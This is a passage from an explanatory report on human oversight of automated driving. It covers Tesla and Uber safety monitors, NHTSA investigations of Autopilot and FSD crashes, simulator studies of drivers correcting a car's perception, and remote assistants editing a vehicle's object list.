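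The second operator in Uber's earlier crews worked on a laptop, checking the car's path and making notes, and so wasn't really watching for hazards. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and made the one in the passenger seat a backup monitor as well as a note-taker. It also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift. These changes are sensible, but Uber also improved the software and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, so its later record can't show how much the second person contributed. A passenger who spots a hazard also lacks the driver's controls and must get the driver to act in time.

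### Tesla's in-car monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car, usually from the front passenger seat. This arrangement was unusual because the employee could watch the road and stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals within normal reach. Tesla later moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips on faster roads, and in January 2026 it began offering some Austin rides with no monitor in the car.

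A person monitoring the car from the passenger seat can respond when it fails to detect a pedestrian, if they act early and stopping is enough. They are less useful when the car has drifted into an oncoming lane, because stopping there may be dangerous and they can't quickly steer out. They also have the same difficulty staying alert as any other safety driver.

There is little evidence on how well the monitors in Tesla's robotaxis caught misreadings. NHTSA asked Tesla about the service on 1 July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), Tesla answered in meetings and asked for confidentiality, so the agency did not publish the answers. To judge the monitors, an outsider would need to know how often they intervened, how many interventions prevented a collision, and how many misreadings they missed. Crash counts include only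 some of the missed misreadings.

Ordinary takeovers are impossible in some of Tesla's newer vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The same day, the agency opened an audit of how Tesla certified the cars under federal safety standards.

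### The Autopilot investigation

Customers who supervise driver assistance do so without a supervisor or a colleague beside them. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of two earlier crashes involving Level 2 systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

NHTSA reviewed a much larger set, 956 crashes, in an investigation that ran from 2021 to April 2024. It began with Teslas that had crashed into parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's less advanced driver-assistance system. Many of the parked vehicles had their warning lights flashing, as Fortune (2024) notes, so an attentive driver should have noticed them easily. In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Where investigators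 had enough data to judge visibility, they found that the hazard had been in view for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those.

Five seconds is roughly twice the average response time in urgent takeover experiments, so lack of time was not the main problem for these drivers. Either they weren't looking, or they were looking but expected the car to deal with the hazard, as did most of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' track tests.

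The investigation could not measure how often drivers intervened successfully, because a driver who saw a parked fire engine and braked would normally have produced no crash report. The 211 crashes show that supervision can fail even when a hazard is obvious, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of similar hazards that drivers handled.

Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 that strengthened Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate.

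### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more capable system that also handles city streets, but in customers' cars it still requires constant supervision. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla started to phase out the radar in its cars and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is software that detects when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

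NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024, after four were reported. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

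In the crashes reviewed so far, FSD generally didn't tell drivers in time that its cameras were impaired. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes with late alerts or none, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

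In these crashes, FSD missed a vehicle and also misjudged how well its cameras could see. The driver could probably see the glare or fog, but had no direct way to tell how much it affected the software. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' simulated fog didn't make that connection without help. It therefore seems unrealistic to expect people to infer the state of the cameras from the weather, especially as people and cameras don't always have trouble with the same light.

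Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA had not established when Tesla released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that direct photon counting, a technique it announced as a breakthrough in April 2025, eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

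NHTSA then sent Tesla a letter dated 2 July. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. For each crash, it requests the number of visibility alerts, whether they were visual, both visual and audible, or not shown to the driver, and reconstructions of what the car's screen displayed just before and during the crash.

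Those reconstructions could provide evidence that display experiments have not. If the screen showed an empty lane while a vehicle was there, investigators could check whether the driver could have noticed the difference. If it showed the vehicle but FSD didn't respond, the display would have been misleading in another way.

NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change in which Tesla turned FSD's degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek. A silent alert may be reasonable if it appears often and early, but people tend to respond more slowly to silent alerts than to audible ones, and a driver looking out of the side window could miss it.

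Tesla had to answer most of the letter by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight questions, including those about individual crashes and photon counting. As of early December 2026, the engineering analysis remains open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall.

NHTSA has a separate investigation into FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. When it opened the case in October 2025, it had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. Traffic lights are among the easiest things for a driver to check, but a car that has been slowing normally can set off again within a second or two, leaving the driver little time to stop it.

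### What recent crash reports add

US rules require carmakers to report fatal crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. These reports can reveal automation's involvement when local accounts don't mention it. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in New Jersey crossed the grass median of a highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe more such matches.

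But a report that the system was engaged doesn't establish that it misread anything. Tesla redacted parts of its New Jersey report, and the public details don't include what the car detected, whether it alerted the driver or what the driver did. The dangerous input may also come from the driver, as it did in a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to the NTSB findings reported in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

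The data are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office added in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a Tesla uses to report it, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go unreported. Crash reports also leave out every correction that worked.

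Comparing crashes per mile would help only if the driving conditions were similar. Drivers may use FSD more on easy roads and switch it off in bad weather or when it behaves oddly, which would make its record look better than manual driving even if it were no safer. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. That would provide the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, but judging how well drivers supervise FSD would also require a count of the times they stepped in and a sample of drives in which they should have.

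### What driver monitoring cameras can improve

Older systems mostly checked for a hand on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. A system with a camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes are pointed, detect closed eyes or a phone, and sound an alert within seconds.

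Uber installed a system like this after the Tempe crash. If an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, it alerts them immediately and sends a report to a supervisor. The main improvement was that someone would now be told, since the earlier camera had recorded the same behaviour without anyone acting on it.

Recordings from the Tempe crash show that the operator looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before impact, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. A camera set to sound an alert after 3 seconds would have caught all seven, as well as a 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes earlier. A supervisor could have called her back long before the car reached the pedestrian.

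The same camera would have helped less with the final glance alone. Its alert would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact, leaving her a little under 2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake fully. Some people could do that, but the average response in experiments with urgent situations was slower. Monitoring is more useful for breaking a habit of looking away than for rescuing a driver who is already looking at a phone when the car misses something.

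Cameras also can't detect when a driver trusts the car too much, because a driver who is ready to brake looks much the same on camera as one who is waiting for the car to brake.

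## Can someone in the car correct a misreading without taking the wheel?

A driver who takes over has to do all the driving, even if the car has misjudged only one pedestrian. Researchers have tried a narrower kind of help called cooperative recognition, in which the car keeps driving and the person supplies one missing judgement, such as whether that pedestrian is about to cross. The car's planner then decides how to use the answer.

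### Asking about one pedestrian

*Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test. Its design is based on the trade-off between missed and phantom hazards. When the software is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross, the car treats them as if they will, and the person's only job is to point out those who won't. The person doesn't have to look for hazards the detector missed, because people are bad at noticing them, or assess pedestrians whose intentions the software is sure of.

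In the experiment, a simulated car drove along a city street at up to 50 km/h while the participant played Tetris on a phone. After at least 90 seconds, an alarm sounded. The touchscreen version showed the view ahead with a red box around one pedestrian, who either wanted to cross or was standing by a parked car, looking at a phone or facing away. The participant had 6 seconds to answer before the car began to slow. Without an answer, it braked gently from about 50 metres away and stopped 10 metres short. Touching the box turned it blue and changed the software's prediction to "not cross", which removed the reason for the car to stop. The participant could reverse the answer until the car had passed.

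Eighteen licensed drivers tried this method and three others. In one, they pressed a button on the steering wheel instead of touching the screen, which still showed the boxes. In the other two, one with the display and one without, they pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

| Method | Needless stops for a standing pedestrian | Drove on when a pedestrian wanted to cross | Correct overall |
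|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, no display | 7 of 53 | 4 of 54 | 89% |
| Accelerator, with display | 10 of 57 | 6 of 54 | 87% |
| Button | 14 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 79% |
| Touchscreen | 5 of 53 | 4 of 53 | 91% |

The touchscreen did best, but its lead over the plain accelerator is too small to mean much. The touchscreen also kept the car's speed significantly steadier than the other methods. The button didn't have this benefit, so answering a question instead of pressing a pedal doesn't by itself improve the driving. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that the button divided people's attention between the screen and the control, whereas the touchscreen put both in one place. The shortest time to collision with crossing pedestrians didn't differ significantly between methods.

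Drivers found both ways of answering less demanding than using the accelerator. They ranked the button first but made the most mistakes with it, so designers shouldn't choose between such interfaces on preference alone.

Even with the touchscreen, the car's lowest speed as it approached a harmless pedestrian averaged 23 km/h. Many answers evidently came too late to prevent most of the slowing. At 50 km/h, the alarm would sound about 130 metres before the pedestrian. Some participants said they couldn't judge a pedestrian's intentions from so far away and wanted to magnify the image.

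The most worrying result is that drivers wrongly cleared four pedestrians with the touchscreen. The design relies on automatic emergency braking to catch such mistakes, but the simulation left out that braking and always followed the driver's answer. The simulator also gave the car the pedestrians' locations and specified which one to ask about. A real detector would have to identify the doubtful cases itself.

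### Naming an object or choosing an action

People can also help a car identify objects. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *CooperationCaptcha*, showed 28 people in a simulator pictures of signs and other objects that the car supposedly couldn't classify. Participants took 4.0 seconds on average to choose an answer from a list, and were right 87.5% of the time. Naming the object aloud took 5.4 seconds. But 25 of the 28 said they hardly looked at the road, because they worked from the picture on the screen. Participants did badly when the answer depended on where the object stood or how it changed, as with a blinking traffic light.

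*ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) replaced the still picture with live video. In one version, 20 people identified eight signs the car had not recognised, and in the other they told the car what to do about them. On average, they identified 6.75 signs correctly but chose the right action for only 4.5. Counting "irrelevant" and "ignore" as correct where they fitted narrowed the gap to 7.3 signs identified and 6.8 correct actions. People trusted the identification version more and found it less mentally demanding.

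When the car has misread a single object, there is a modest argument for correcting its perception rather than its path, because a person can read a sign without knowing what the rest of the traffic is doing. Choosing an action can still be quicker than identifying the sign when many signs look alike and the exact one doesn't matter.

Answers took about 6 seconds on average in both versions. Colley and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 50 km/h that detects an unreadable sign 100 metres ahead can hold its speed for 4.4 seconds, then brake gently for 5.6 seconds and stop at the sign. An average answer would arrive after the car had started braking. The simulated town had no other traffic, and a driver with another car close behind might rush their answer.

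Neither system helps with a silent failure, because the car asks only when it realises that it is unsure.

### Warning the car about another driver

Researchers at the Honda Research Institute Europe let drivers volunteer information instead of waiting for a question. In the first experiment, reported in *Watch out!* (Wang, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth, 2020), drivers in a simulator looked at a vehicle that worried them and said "Watch out". An experimenter secretly playing the part of the automation then slowed the car or changed lanes.

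In *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021) connected the idea to software that had already driven on public highways. The software estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to cut in, using its position and movement. It doesn't account for a truck's lane being about to end, but a driver can see that. When the driver looks at the truck and presses a button, the software sets the truck's probability of cutting in to 1. The setting lasts until the truck has changed lanes or no longer matters.

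Changing the estimated chance that the truck will cut in can change how the car drives. In a simplified example with invented penalties, suppose keeping speed has a penalty of 0 if the truck stays in its lane and 50 if it cuts in, while slowing down has a penalty of 10 either way. With a 10% chance of a cut-in, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 5, so the planner keeps going. When the driver's warning raises the estimate to 100%, the expected penalty rises to 50 and the planner slows down. The driver doesn't have to decide whether braking or changing lanes is better.

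Eye trackers are too imprecise for the software to require that the driver's gaze land exactly on the vehicle. An error of 2 degrees moves the measured line of sight by nearly 3 metres at 80 metres away. The software picks the vehicle with the smallest angle to the driver's gaze and turns it red on a display so the driver can check the choice.

In *Hybrid Eyes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested a version called PreCoAD with 15 people, who confirmed each selection by tapping the steering wheel twice. Each person took three simulated highway drives of about 12 minutes and could give warnings only in the second. The situations included merging traffic, tailgating and a driver who swerved as if drunk. The number of times the car came within 2 seconds of a vehicle ahead fell from 7.0 to 4.8 per drive, and the total time it spent that close fell by a fifth. These are useful gains in comfort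 and safety margin, but they provide little evidence about crashes, because the software already reacted safely once another vehicle started to move over.

Only 49% of the warnings changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary because the gap was already big enough. In other cases the software ignored vehicles more than 100 metres away, or didn't predict lane changes before the road markings allowed them. Nine of the 15 people found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened, and some repeated their warnings. Trust in the automation didn't change.

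A short reply from the car, such as "truck noted, gap is large enough", might have helped. Drivers also didn't know which hazards the car had already predicted, so they couldn't tell when a warning would give it new information. *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech By Letting The Car* (Chemello, 2026) describes a program designed by MIT researchers that reports to a person what it saw and was doing. If such messages came early enough, drivers could avoid giving some unnecessary warnings.

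The 2021 paper argues that this kind of input cannot compromise safety, because the software still plans the manoeuvre. That is nearly right, but braking for an imagined cut-in can surprise the driver behind, and an unnecessary lane change has its own risks. Setting the probability to exactly 1 also stops the planner from preparing for the truck to stay where it is, so a high value below 1 would be safer.

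The more serious limit is that the driver can select only a vehicle the software has already detected. A driver who looks at a cyclist the car has missed will either hear an error sound or mark the wrong road user. ORIAS also excludes objects the car cannot perceive. If the car misses a pedestrian straight ahead, the driver may have little more than a second to act, and none of these interfaces can substitute for braking.

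### Confirming that the road is clear

A slow vehicle can block a following car's view of oncoming traffic. In *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019), a simulated car in this position prompted its driver with "Would you like to overtake?" If the driver approved on a touchscreen, the car steered into the oncoming lane by itself. Either the driver or the car could cancel the move during the 2 to 3 seconds it took to change lanes.

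Thirty-two drivers each approved 12 overtaking manoeuvres between rounds of a memory game. The oncoming lane was clear every time the car requested approval. Then, without warning, the car requested approval while another vehicle was approaching from 246 metres away. The two cars would meet in about 5 seconds, so the driver only had to wait for the other vehicle to pass before approving.

Eight drivers (25%) did so. Four approved too early but cancelled the move themselves. The other 20 made at least one approval that the car had to cancel, typically when the oncoming vehicle was less than 90 metres away and would meet them in under 2 seconds. Drivers had also stopped checking behind them, and only six of the 27 with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before responding.

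The task was deliberately hard. The car followed only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle, which blocked much of the driver's view, and the earlier trials had taught people to expect an empty lane. Some may also have relied on the car to refuse a dangerous request. One participant said she had tried approving and cancelling just to get a better look. But drivers of real cars would also often have to decide with a poor view, and after a long run of uneventful approvals.

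Half the drivers had to keep a finger on the button throughout the lane change, and lifting it cancelled the move. The others tapped once to approve and again to cancel. Drivers who caught their own mistake did so after about 0.1 seconds when holding and 2.0 seconds when tapping, although that comparison included only eight cancellations. A later design in *Should I stay or Should I go?* addresses the blocked view with a "sneak peek" that lets the driver move the car sideways to look past the vehicle ahead before deciding.

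### What a car should accept at once

A car should require more proof before it lets a person remove a hazard it has detected than before it lets them add one, because wrongly removing a hazard can cause a crash, while wrongly adding one usually delays everyone a little.

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real once the person has given an answer. Let C be the cost of a crash and D the cost of slowing for nothing. The car should slow when:

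p × C > (1 − p) × D

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop (an invented ratio), the car should slow whenever the probability that it would otherwise crash is above about 0.01%. Almost any sincere warning meets that threshold, so the car can act on it immediately, as long as it slows gently.

Removing a hazard requires much stronger evidence. With Kuribayashi and colleagues' touchscreen, drivers cleared 48 of 53 pedestrians who did not want to cross and 4 of 53 who did. If 5% of the pedestrians a car asks about intend to cross, then about 0.4% of those whom drivers clear would still intend to, which is more than 40 times the limit. Over 1,000 questions, the answers would prevent about 860 needless stops, but drivers would clear about four people who were about to step out. This estimate rests on four mistakes, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower. Half the pedestrians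 in the experiment wanted to cross, and drivers who rarely met such pedestrians might clear people more carelessly.

The car can still use such an answer without relying on it completely. It can keep the pedestrian in its object list, change only the prediction, and pass slowly instead of stopping. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7 m/s², it needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7.5 metres from 30 km/h. Passing at 30 km/h would avoid most of the delay and make it much easier to stop in time if the answer is wrong.

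The same reasoning suggests different treatment for different inputs:

| Input | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| "That truck may pull out" | Accept at once and open a gap gently |
| "She isn't going to cross" | Slow down less, keep tracking her, and drop the answer if she moves towards the road |
| "The oncoming lane is clear" | Check with the car's own sensors before committing to the lane |
| "The sign says 100 km/h", on a city street | Refuse |
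| "Ignore that object", when lidar and cameras both detect something solid | Refuse |

Colley and colleagues propose the check on implausible speed limits. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest giving a person's answer less weight when a monitoring camera shows they aren't concentrating. Walch and colleagues suggest that the car reject a driver's approval if the driver hasn't checked the traffic.

The asymmetry weakens when slowing is dangerous. If a car brakes hard for a phantom object on a motorway with a truck close behind, removing the phantom quickly could prevent a crash. A supervising driver can already override the braking with the accelerator, which is faster than answering a question. For a stopped car, a phantom object mostly causes delay, so a remote assistant can deal with it.

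### What drivers and passengers can do today

Current products let people tell the car mainly where to go. In December 2025, Tesla began letting drivers set destinations and add, remove or reorder stops by speaking to the Grok chatbot, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). If Full Self-Driving is on, the car then drives the new route. But Grok cannot affect lane choice, braking or parking, as Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla to Let Drivers Give Verbal FSD Instructions, Musk Confirms* explains. The article adds that, for some owners, Grok has acknowledged a navigation command but not carried it out properly, a fault that would matter much more if the command concerned a hazard.

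Tesla plans to go further. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported in July that the company was working on letting drivers give spoken instructions such as "turn left at the stop sign ahead". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in June that voice control would arrive in about three months, but Tesla had not announced a release date. For now, a driver can sometimes get the software to take a different route at a junction by switching on the turn signal early.

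These instructions change the destination or the path. A driver who says "turn left" doesn't tell the car that it has overlooked a cyclist, and the sources describe no command that would add the cyclist to its scene representation. A model trained to follow language might one day use a spoken correction, but it would still have to connect the words to the right place on the road.

Waymo's riders have even less influence over the driving. They can contact a support agent or ask the car to pull over. In its newer Ojai vehicles they can also talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), Gemini can pass on a request to pull over but controls no other part of the car's movement or route, and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) says it operates entirely independently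 of the driving software. So if a rider tells Gemini about a child between two parked cars, the warning doesn't reach the car's perception system.

A request to pull over may take the car away from a hazard, but it doesn't correct the car's list of detected objects. The car also relies on the same perception to find a suitable place to stop. A support agent could pass a rider's complaint to engineers or a remote assistant, but a phone call is far too slow when a pedestrian is a few seconds ahead.

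Separating a chatbot from the driving software is sensible because speech recognition makes mistakes, passengers joke, and a general-purpose assistant that could remove obstacles from what the car perceives would be dangerous. By the reasoning above, a simple warning button would be much safer to connect, since a bored passenger could normally do no more than make the car drive cautiously. Waymo would still have to limit how often and how sharply the button could slow the car.

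### Should a car ask its passengers?

Unlike a remote assistant, a passenger is already at the scene and can see other drivers' gestures without relying on a video link. Brand, Baumann and Schmitz (2024), in *Bridging system limits with human–machine‑cooperation*, tested whether people would want to help an automated car that had reached its limits in city traffic. Participants in a simulator tried four methods, from pressing a single button to driving manually. They found the methods that required less involvement more comfortable and less demanding, and rated all four as safe. They preferred to be more involved in situations that seemed more dangerous.

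But those situations weren't urgent, and a passenger can feel safe and still give a wrong answer. A passenger who can continue by pressing one button may press it automatically, as most of the drivers did when they approved an overtaking manoeuvre. Taking full control might make passengers look more carefully, but that isn't possible in a robotaxi whose passengers have no usable controls.

Robotaxi passengers are also less prepared than the people in these experiments. Kuribayashi and colleagues' participants all held driving licences and practised each method first. A robotaxi may carry someone who has never driven, is drunk or asleep, or is sitting in the back with a poor view of the road. Waymo's new cars have a "Calm Mode" that dims the screen and shows very little trip information. That suits a passenger who has no duty to watch, but it leaves them poorly prepared to answer a question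 within 6 seconds.

Passengers also have a reason to answer carelessly. Someone late for a flight gains from telling the car that a pedestrian won't cross, while the pedestrian bears most of the risk. Asking two passengers wouldn't solve this, since both want to arrive on time.

A robotaxi could reasonably ask its passengers about things only they know, such as which entrance they want. It could also let them report a hazard at any time. Before relying on a passenger's word that the way is clear, it would need to be stationary, confirm that the passenger had looked, and be able to check the answer as it crept forward. If nobody replied, it could stay stopped and ask a remote assistant.

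## How do remote assistants correct a car's reading of the scene?

Remote assistants usually have more time than a driver, because a car that asks for help has often stopped or slowed down. Most tools in use let them answer a question about the scene or suggest a path. Researchers in Munich have built a more direct method, perception modification, in which the assistant edits the object list and occupancy grid before the car plans its path.

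### Clearing a phantom object

Suppose a car stops in a one-way street because its software has detected an object in an empty lane. In the method Feiler and Diermeyer built in a simulator, the car contacts a control centre over the mobile network, and an assistant connects to the car.

The assistant sees a three-dimensional view with the car in the middle. Software projects the camera video onto a sphere around the car and draws the car's representation of the scene over it. Detected objects appear as blue boxes, lidar returns as red points, occupied grid cells as red rectangles and the planned path as white lines. A blue box over bare asphalt suggests that the car has detected an object that isn't there. The assistant's check is easier than a supervising driver's because the assistant only has to examine whatever is blocking the path.

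The assistant then clicks on the ground to draw a polygon around an area that looks drivable. The software tags the detections inside the polygon as "ignored" in both the object list and the occupancy grid. If it removed an object from the list but left its grid cells marked as occupied, the planner would still find no way through.

In planning mode, the car doesn't move. The display shows which detections the polygon affects and what path the car would now take, so the assistant can spot a badly drawn polygon before it does any harm. Pressing a key switches to driving mode, and the car sets off. The assistant watches the marked area and must withdraw the marking if something makes the area unsafe. Feiler and Diermeyer recommend limiting the car's speed to leave time for this.

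The method needs only one extra piece of software between perception and planning. The car still plans its path, steers and brakes for itself, and it handles everything outside the polygon as usual.

Feiler and Diermeyer tried five cases:

| What the software detected | What was really there |
|---|---|
| Phantom in the object list only | Empty road |
| Phantom in the occupancy grid only | Empty road |
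| Phantom in both | Empty road |
| Phantom in the grid, 1 metre in front of a real object | The real object, with empty road in front of it |
| A real object | The same object |

When the car had stopped needlessly, the assistant could correct the scene representation, and the car drove on. The assistant also recognised when the car was right to stop. The fourth case needs the most care, because a polygon drawn a metre too long would also remove the real object from the representation.

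These tests show that the method can work, but not how reliably people use it. The simulated planner could only drive straight ahead and slow down for obstacles, and the paper gives no error rates or completion times. Feiler and Diermeyer expected the method to be less demanding than remote driving but didn't measure workload.

Feiler (2022), in *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz*, set out to measure the strain on remote assistants in a later simulator study. Trained participants handled the same 12 situations twice, once with perception modification and once by steering and controlling the speed remotely. Feiler recorded their heart activity and skin conductance and gave them a workload questionnaire. He didn't assume that the easier method would cause less strain, because monotonous work can be tiring too.

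Editing the car's scene representation, known as perception modification, imposed less mental load than remote driving, according to a summary in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024). But remote driving is very demanding, so this result doesn't show that perception modification is easier than other methods, such as drawing a path.

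### Why the method doesn't suit missed objects

Perception modification starts with a request for help, and a car that has failed to detect an object doesn't send one. A car that overlooked a pedestrian would probably pass or hit them before an assistant could connect.

The 2021 version also has no tool for adding an object. The assistant can only mark an area as drivable, which removes detections. An assistant who noticed a pedestrian without a box could leave that area unmarked, but this would not make the car brake.

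An assistant can even create a missed object by mistake. Once the assistant marks an area, the car no longer protects people there in the normal way, so the assistant has to watch for a child running into it. Suppose the video is 0.25 seconds old, the assistant takes a second to react and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the car. At 10 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres before it starts to brake. At 30 km/h, it travels 12.5 metres. (These delays are illustrative.)

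A safer design might ignore only the detection the assistant had checked and keep reacting to anything new. That could be difficult with a phantom object that flickers, because the software may treat each reappearance as a new object. Marking an area avoids this problem but removes more of the car's own protection.

Assistants also need to recognise when they can't judge the scene. Feiler and Diermeyer mention blind spots and objects that hide part of the road. Even if a display draws the car's detections precisely over the video, it may not show a person standing behind a parked van.

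Brecht and colleagues write that developers could extend the method to other object properties, the map, the drivable area or predicted movements. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) present an extension and a proof of concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*. A tool for adding objects could help an assistant who notices that a car has overlooked a road worker, but only if the car has already stopped for some other reason.

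### Editing the scene or choosing a path

Brecht and colleagues compared perception modification with other ways of helping a car remotely. They showed eight experts from research and industry simulated videos of five situations in which a car had got stuck, then asked them to rate how each of six methods would perform.

In three of the methods, a person drives remotely. They can control the car directly, use shared control (which adds automatic collision avoidance), or draw an exact trajectory for the car to follow. In the other three, the car still drives itself, and the assistant sets waypoints, chooses from paths the car suggests, or modifies the car's perception.

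The table shows how the experts ranked five of the methods, with 1 as the best. Drawing a trajectory ranked fifth or sixth in every situation.

| Situation | Modify perception | Choose a suggested path | Set waypoints | Shared control | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object in bad weather | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Car waits for a badly parked vehicle to go first | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
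| Double-parked vehicle beside a solid centre line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Left turn through busy oncoming traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Perception modification worked best when one identifiable error was holding up the car. In the third situation, for example, the car mistook a parked vehicle for one about to move, and the assistant could correct that error. The method did worst at the busy junction, where half the experts thought it couldn't solve the problem because it wasn't clear what the assistant should change.

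Shared control shows why correcting the scene representation itself can matter. It ranked first overall but last for the phantom object. Its collision avoidance relies on the car's perception, so it may stop the remote driver from passing an object that isn't there. Brecht and colleagues say remote drivers using shared control would need a way to correct or overrule perception. Choosing a suggested path has a similar weakness, because a planner that treats the phantom as real may never suggest driving straight through it.

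The experts also ranked the methods on five general measures. Perception modification came first for completion time, mental demand and robustness to a poor connection. It came third for the risk from human error. It came last for controllability, which includes how well an assistant can judge a situation and take countermeasures, and this is a serious weakness because the method makes the assistant responsible for part of the road.

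These are expert opinions about methods that nobody used during the workshop. The institute that ran the workshop had also developed perception modification, and Diermeyer worked on both papers. The rankings are useful for choosing what to test next, but they can't measure how often real assistants would make mistakes.

Even if the rankings are right, perception modification would solve only some of the problems that stop automated cars. Brecht and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,629 disengagements in California between December 2020 and November 2021. Object detection caused the most, 708, followed by path planning with 669. The 708 include problems other than phantom objects, so they don't show how many cars an assistant could have helped by removing a detection.

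In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested three of the path-based methods in working software. Twenty-three participants with no experience of remote control used a single screen to guide simulated cars through roadworks. They drew a path by dragging the mouse, clicked a series of waypoints, or chose from up to three paths that the car suggested. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all.

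| Average score | Choose a suggested path | Set waypoints | Draw a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on 20-point scales (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |

Cars also waited the least time when assistants chose a suggested path. Assistants missed the most requests when they drew paths, and the difference became much larger with four cars. Drawing a path takes repeated manual work, which leaves less time for the next car.

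This comparison favored suggested paths because the car always offered at least one good path. A real car that has misread the scene might offer only bad ones. Colley and colleagues suggest using waypoints instead, which would help with unusual roadworks but not necessarily with a phantom object. The ROADS study didn't include perception modification, so it can't show whether that method would have been faster.

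The results are also weak support for giving each assistant several cars. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, even though the participants were young and rested and had no connection delay. The paper concludes that people were most satisfied with two requests, but on its satisfaction scale, where lower is better, two requests scored 0.47 and one scored −0.86.

### What companies let their assistants do

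On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied. Their replies are unusually detailed about current practice, but they are the companies' own descriptions and leave out much of what Markey requested. None describes a tool for editing the object list or occupancy grid.

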